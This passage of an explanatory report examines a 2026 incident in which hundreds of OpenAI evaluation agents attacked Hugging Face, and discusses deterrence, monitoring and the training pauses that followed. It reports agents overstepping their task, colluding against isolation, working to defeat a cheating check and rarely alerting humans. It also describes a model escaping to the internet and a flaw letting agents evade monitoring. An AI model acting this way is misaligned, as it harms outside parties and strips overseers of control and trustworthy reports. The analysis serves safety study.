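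A rule that halted the evaluation at every such alert would have stopped that run two weeks before the attack. Whether a company could tolerate the rule depends on how many harmless alerts the tool produces. The rule would also have needed a strict condition for restarting, because OpenAI intervened on 5 July but allowed the evaluations to continue two days later, believing it had dealt with the problem.

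### What the agents expected if they were caught

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task. In a scan of the records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

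A flaw in the test gave many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They also believed the scoring system would check how they obtained an answer and disqualify them for cheating, but they put enormous effort into defeating the check instead of stopping. METR thinks the main motive for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI had never switched the check on. The agents had already found a way to cheat that would have given them a passing score, but their belief that the check was active helped push them into attacking another company. A developer who tries to deter an AI with a fictional switch runs a similar risk, because the AI might believe in the switch and go looking for it.

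This seems to conflict with the experiment in which a stated chance of an audit reduced misconduct, but the situations differed. Many of the July agents had nothing to gain from honest work, so *C* was close to 0. They also had time and help, and thought they might beat the check. An audit probably deters best when an AI can succeed honestly and sees no way to interfere with the audit.

Some agents also took risks that the simple deterrence model would not predict. They volunteered for experiments that might end their own runs, because the others would learn from the result. One that expected to fail its task reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In the deterrence model, these agents had a positive *S*, which is what a defiant AI still gains after shutdown. With *C* close to 0, even a perfect mechanism might not have deterred them. However, they were risking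 the end of one test run, and might have reasoned differently about the permanent deletion of their model.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They couldn't question the main model, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. They don't know why many of the attacking agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The attack had largely died down before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so the unexplained stop may have limited it more than any deliberate shutdown did.

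Ordinary instructions may affect how AI systems behave more than threats do. In a test that OpenAI designed and ran itself after the incident, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

### Two pauses ordered by people

OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing some of its training. In August it announced it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI later stressed that the pause "did not halt all research".

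OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. According to a Russian news report, Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, the company estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models.

The second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. It had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it repaired the faults and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

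The pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7 percent of a year. They suggest that a company will accept a partial stop when it expects to restart soon, but they are weak evidence that anyone would let every licence expire on chips that hospitals and banks depend on. People also chose what to stop, what to leave running and when the repairs were good enough. The designers of an automatic shutdown would have to make those decisions in advance.

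OpenAI used both pauses to repair its systems, and there is no evidence that it had warned the models that misconduct would lead to a pause, so neither pause tested deterrence. The September incident came after OpenAI had shut down the model mainly responsible for the July incident, but nothing indicates that the later model knew about the shutdown or could have learned from it.

Outsiders could not easily check the repairs. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. On 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had disclosed weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,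 but they had not verified this.
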